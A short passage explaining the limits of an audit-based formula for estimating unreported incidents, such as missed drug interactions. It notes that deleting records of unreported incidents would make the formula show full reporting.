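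No formula can count mistakes that neither the staff nor the auditors would recognise, such as a missed drug interaction that no pharmacist had checked. Dishonest customers can also defeat the method by deleting the records of every incident they did not report. The audit could then find only reported incidents. If it found 10, all of them would be among the 40 reported, and the formula would give a total of 40, as if customers had reported everything.
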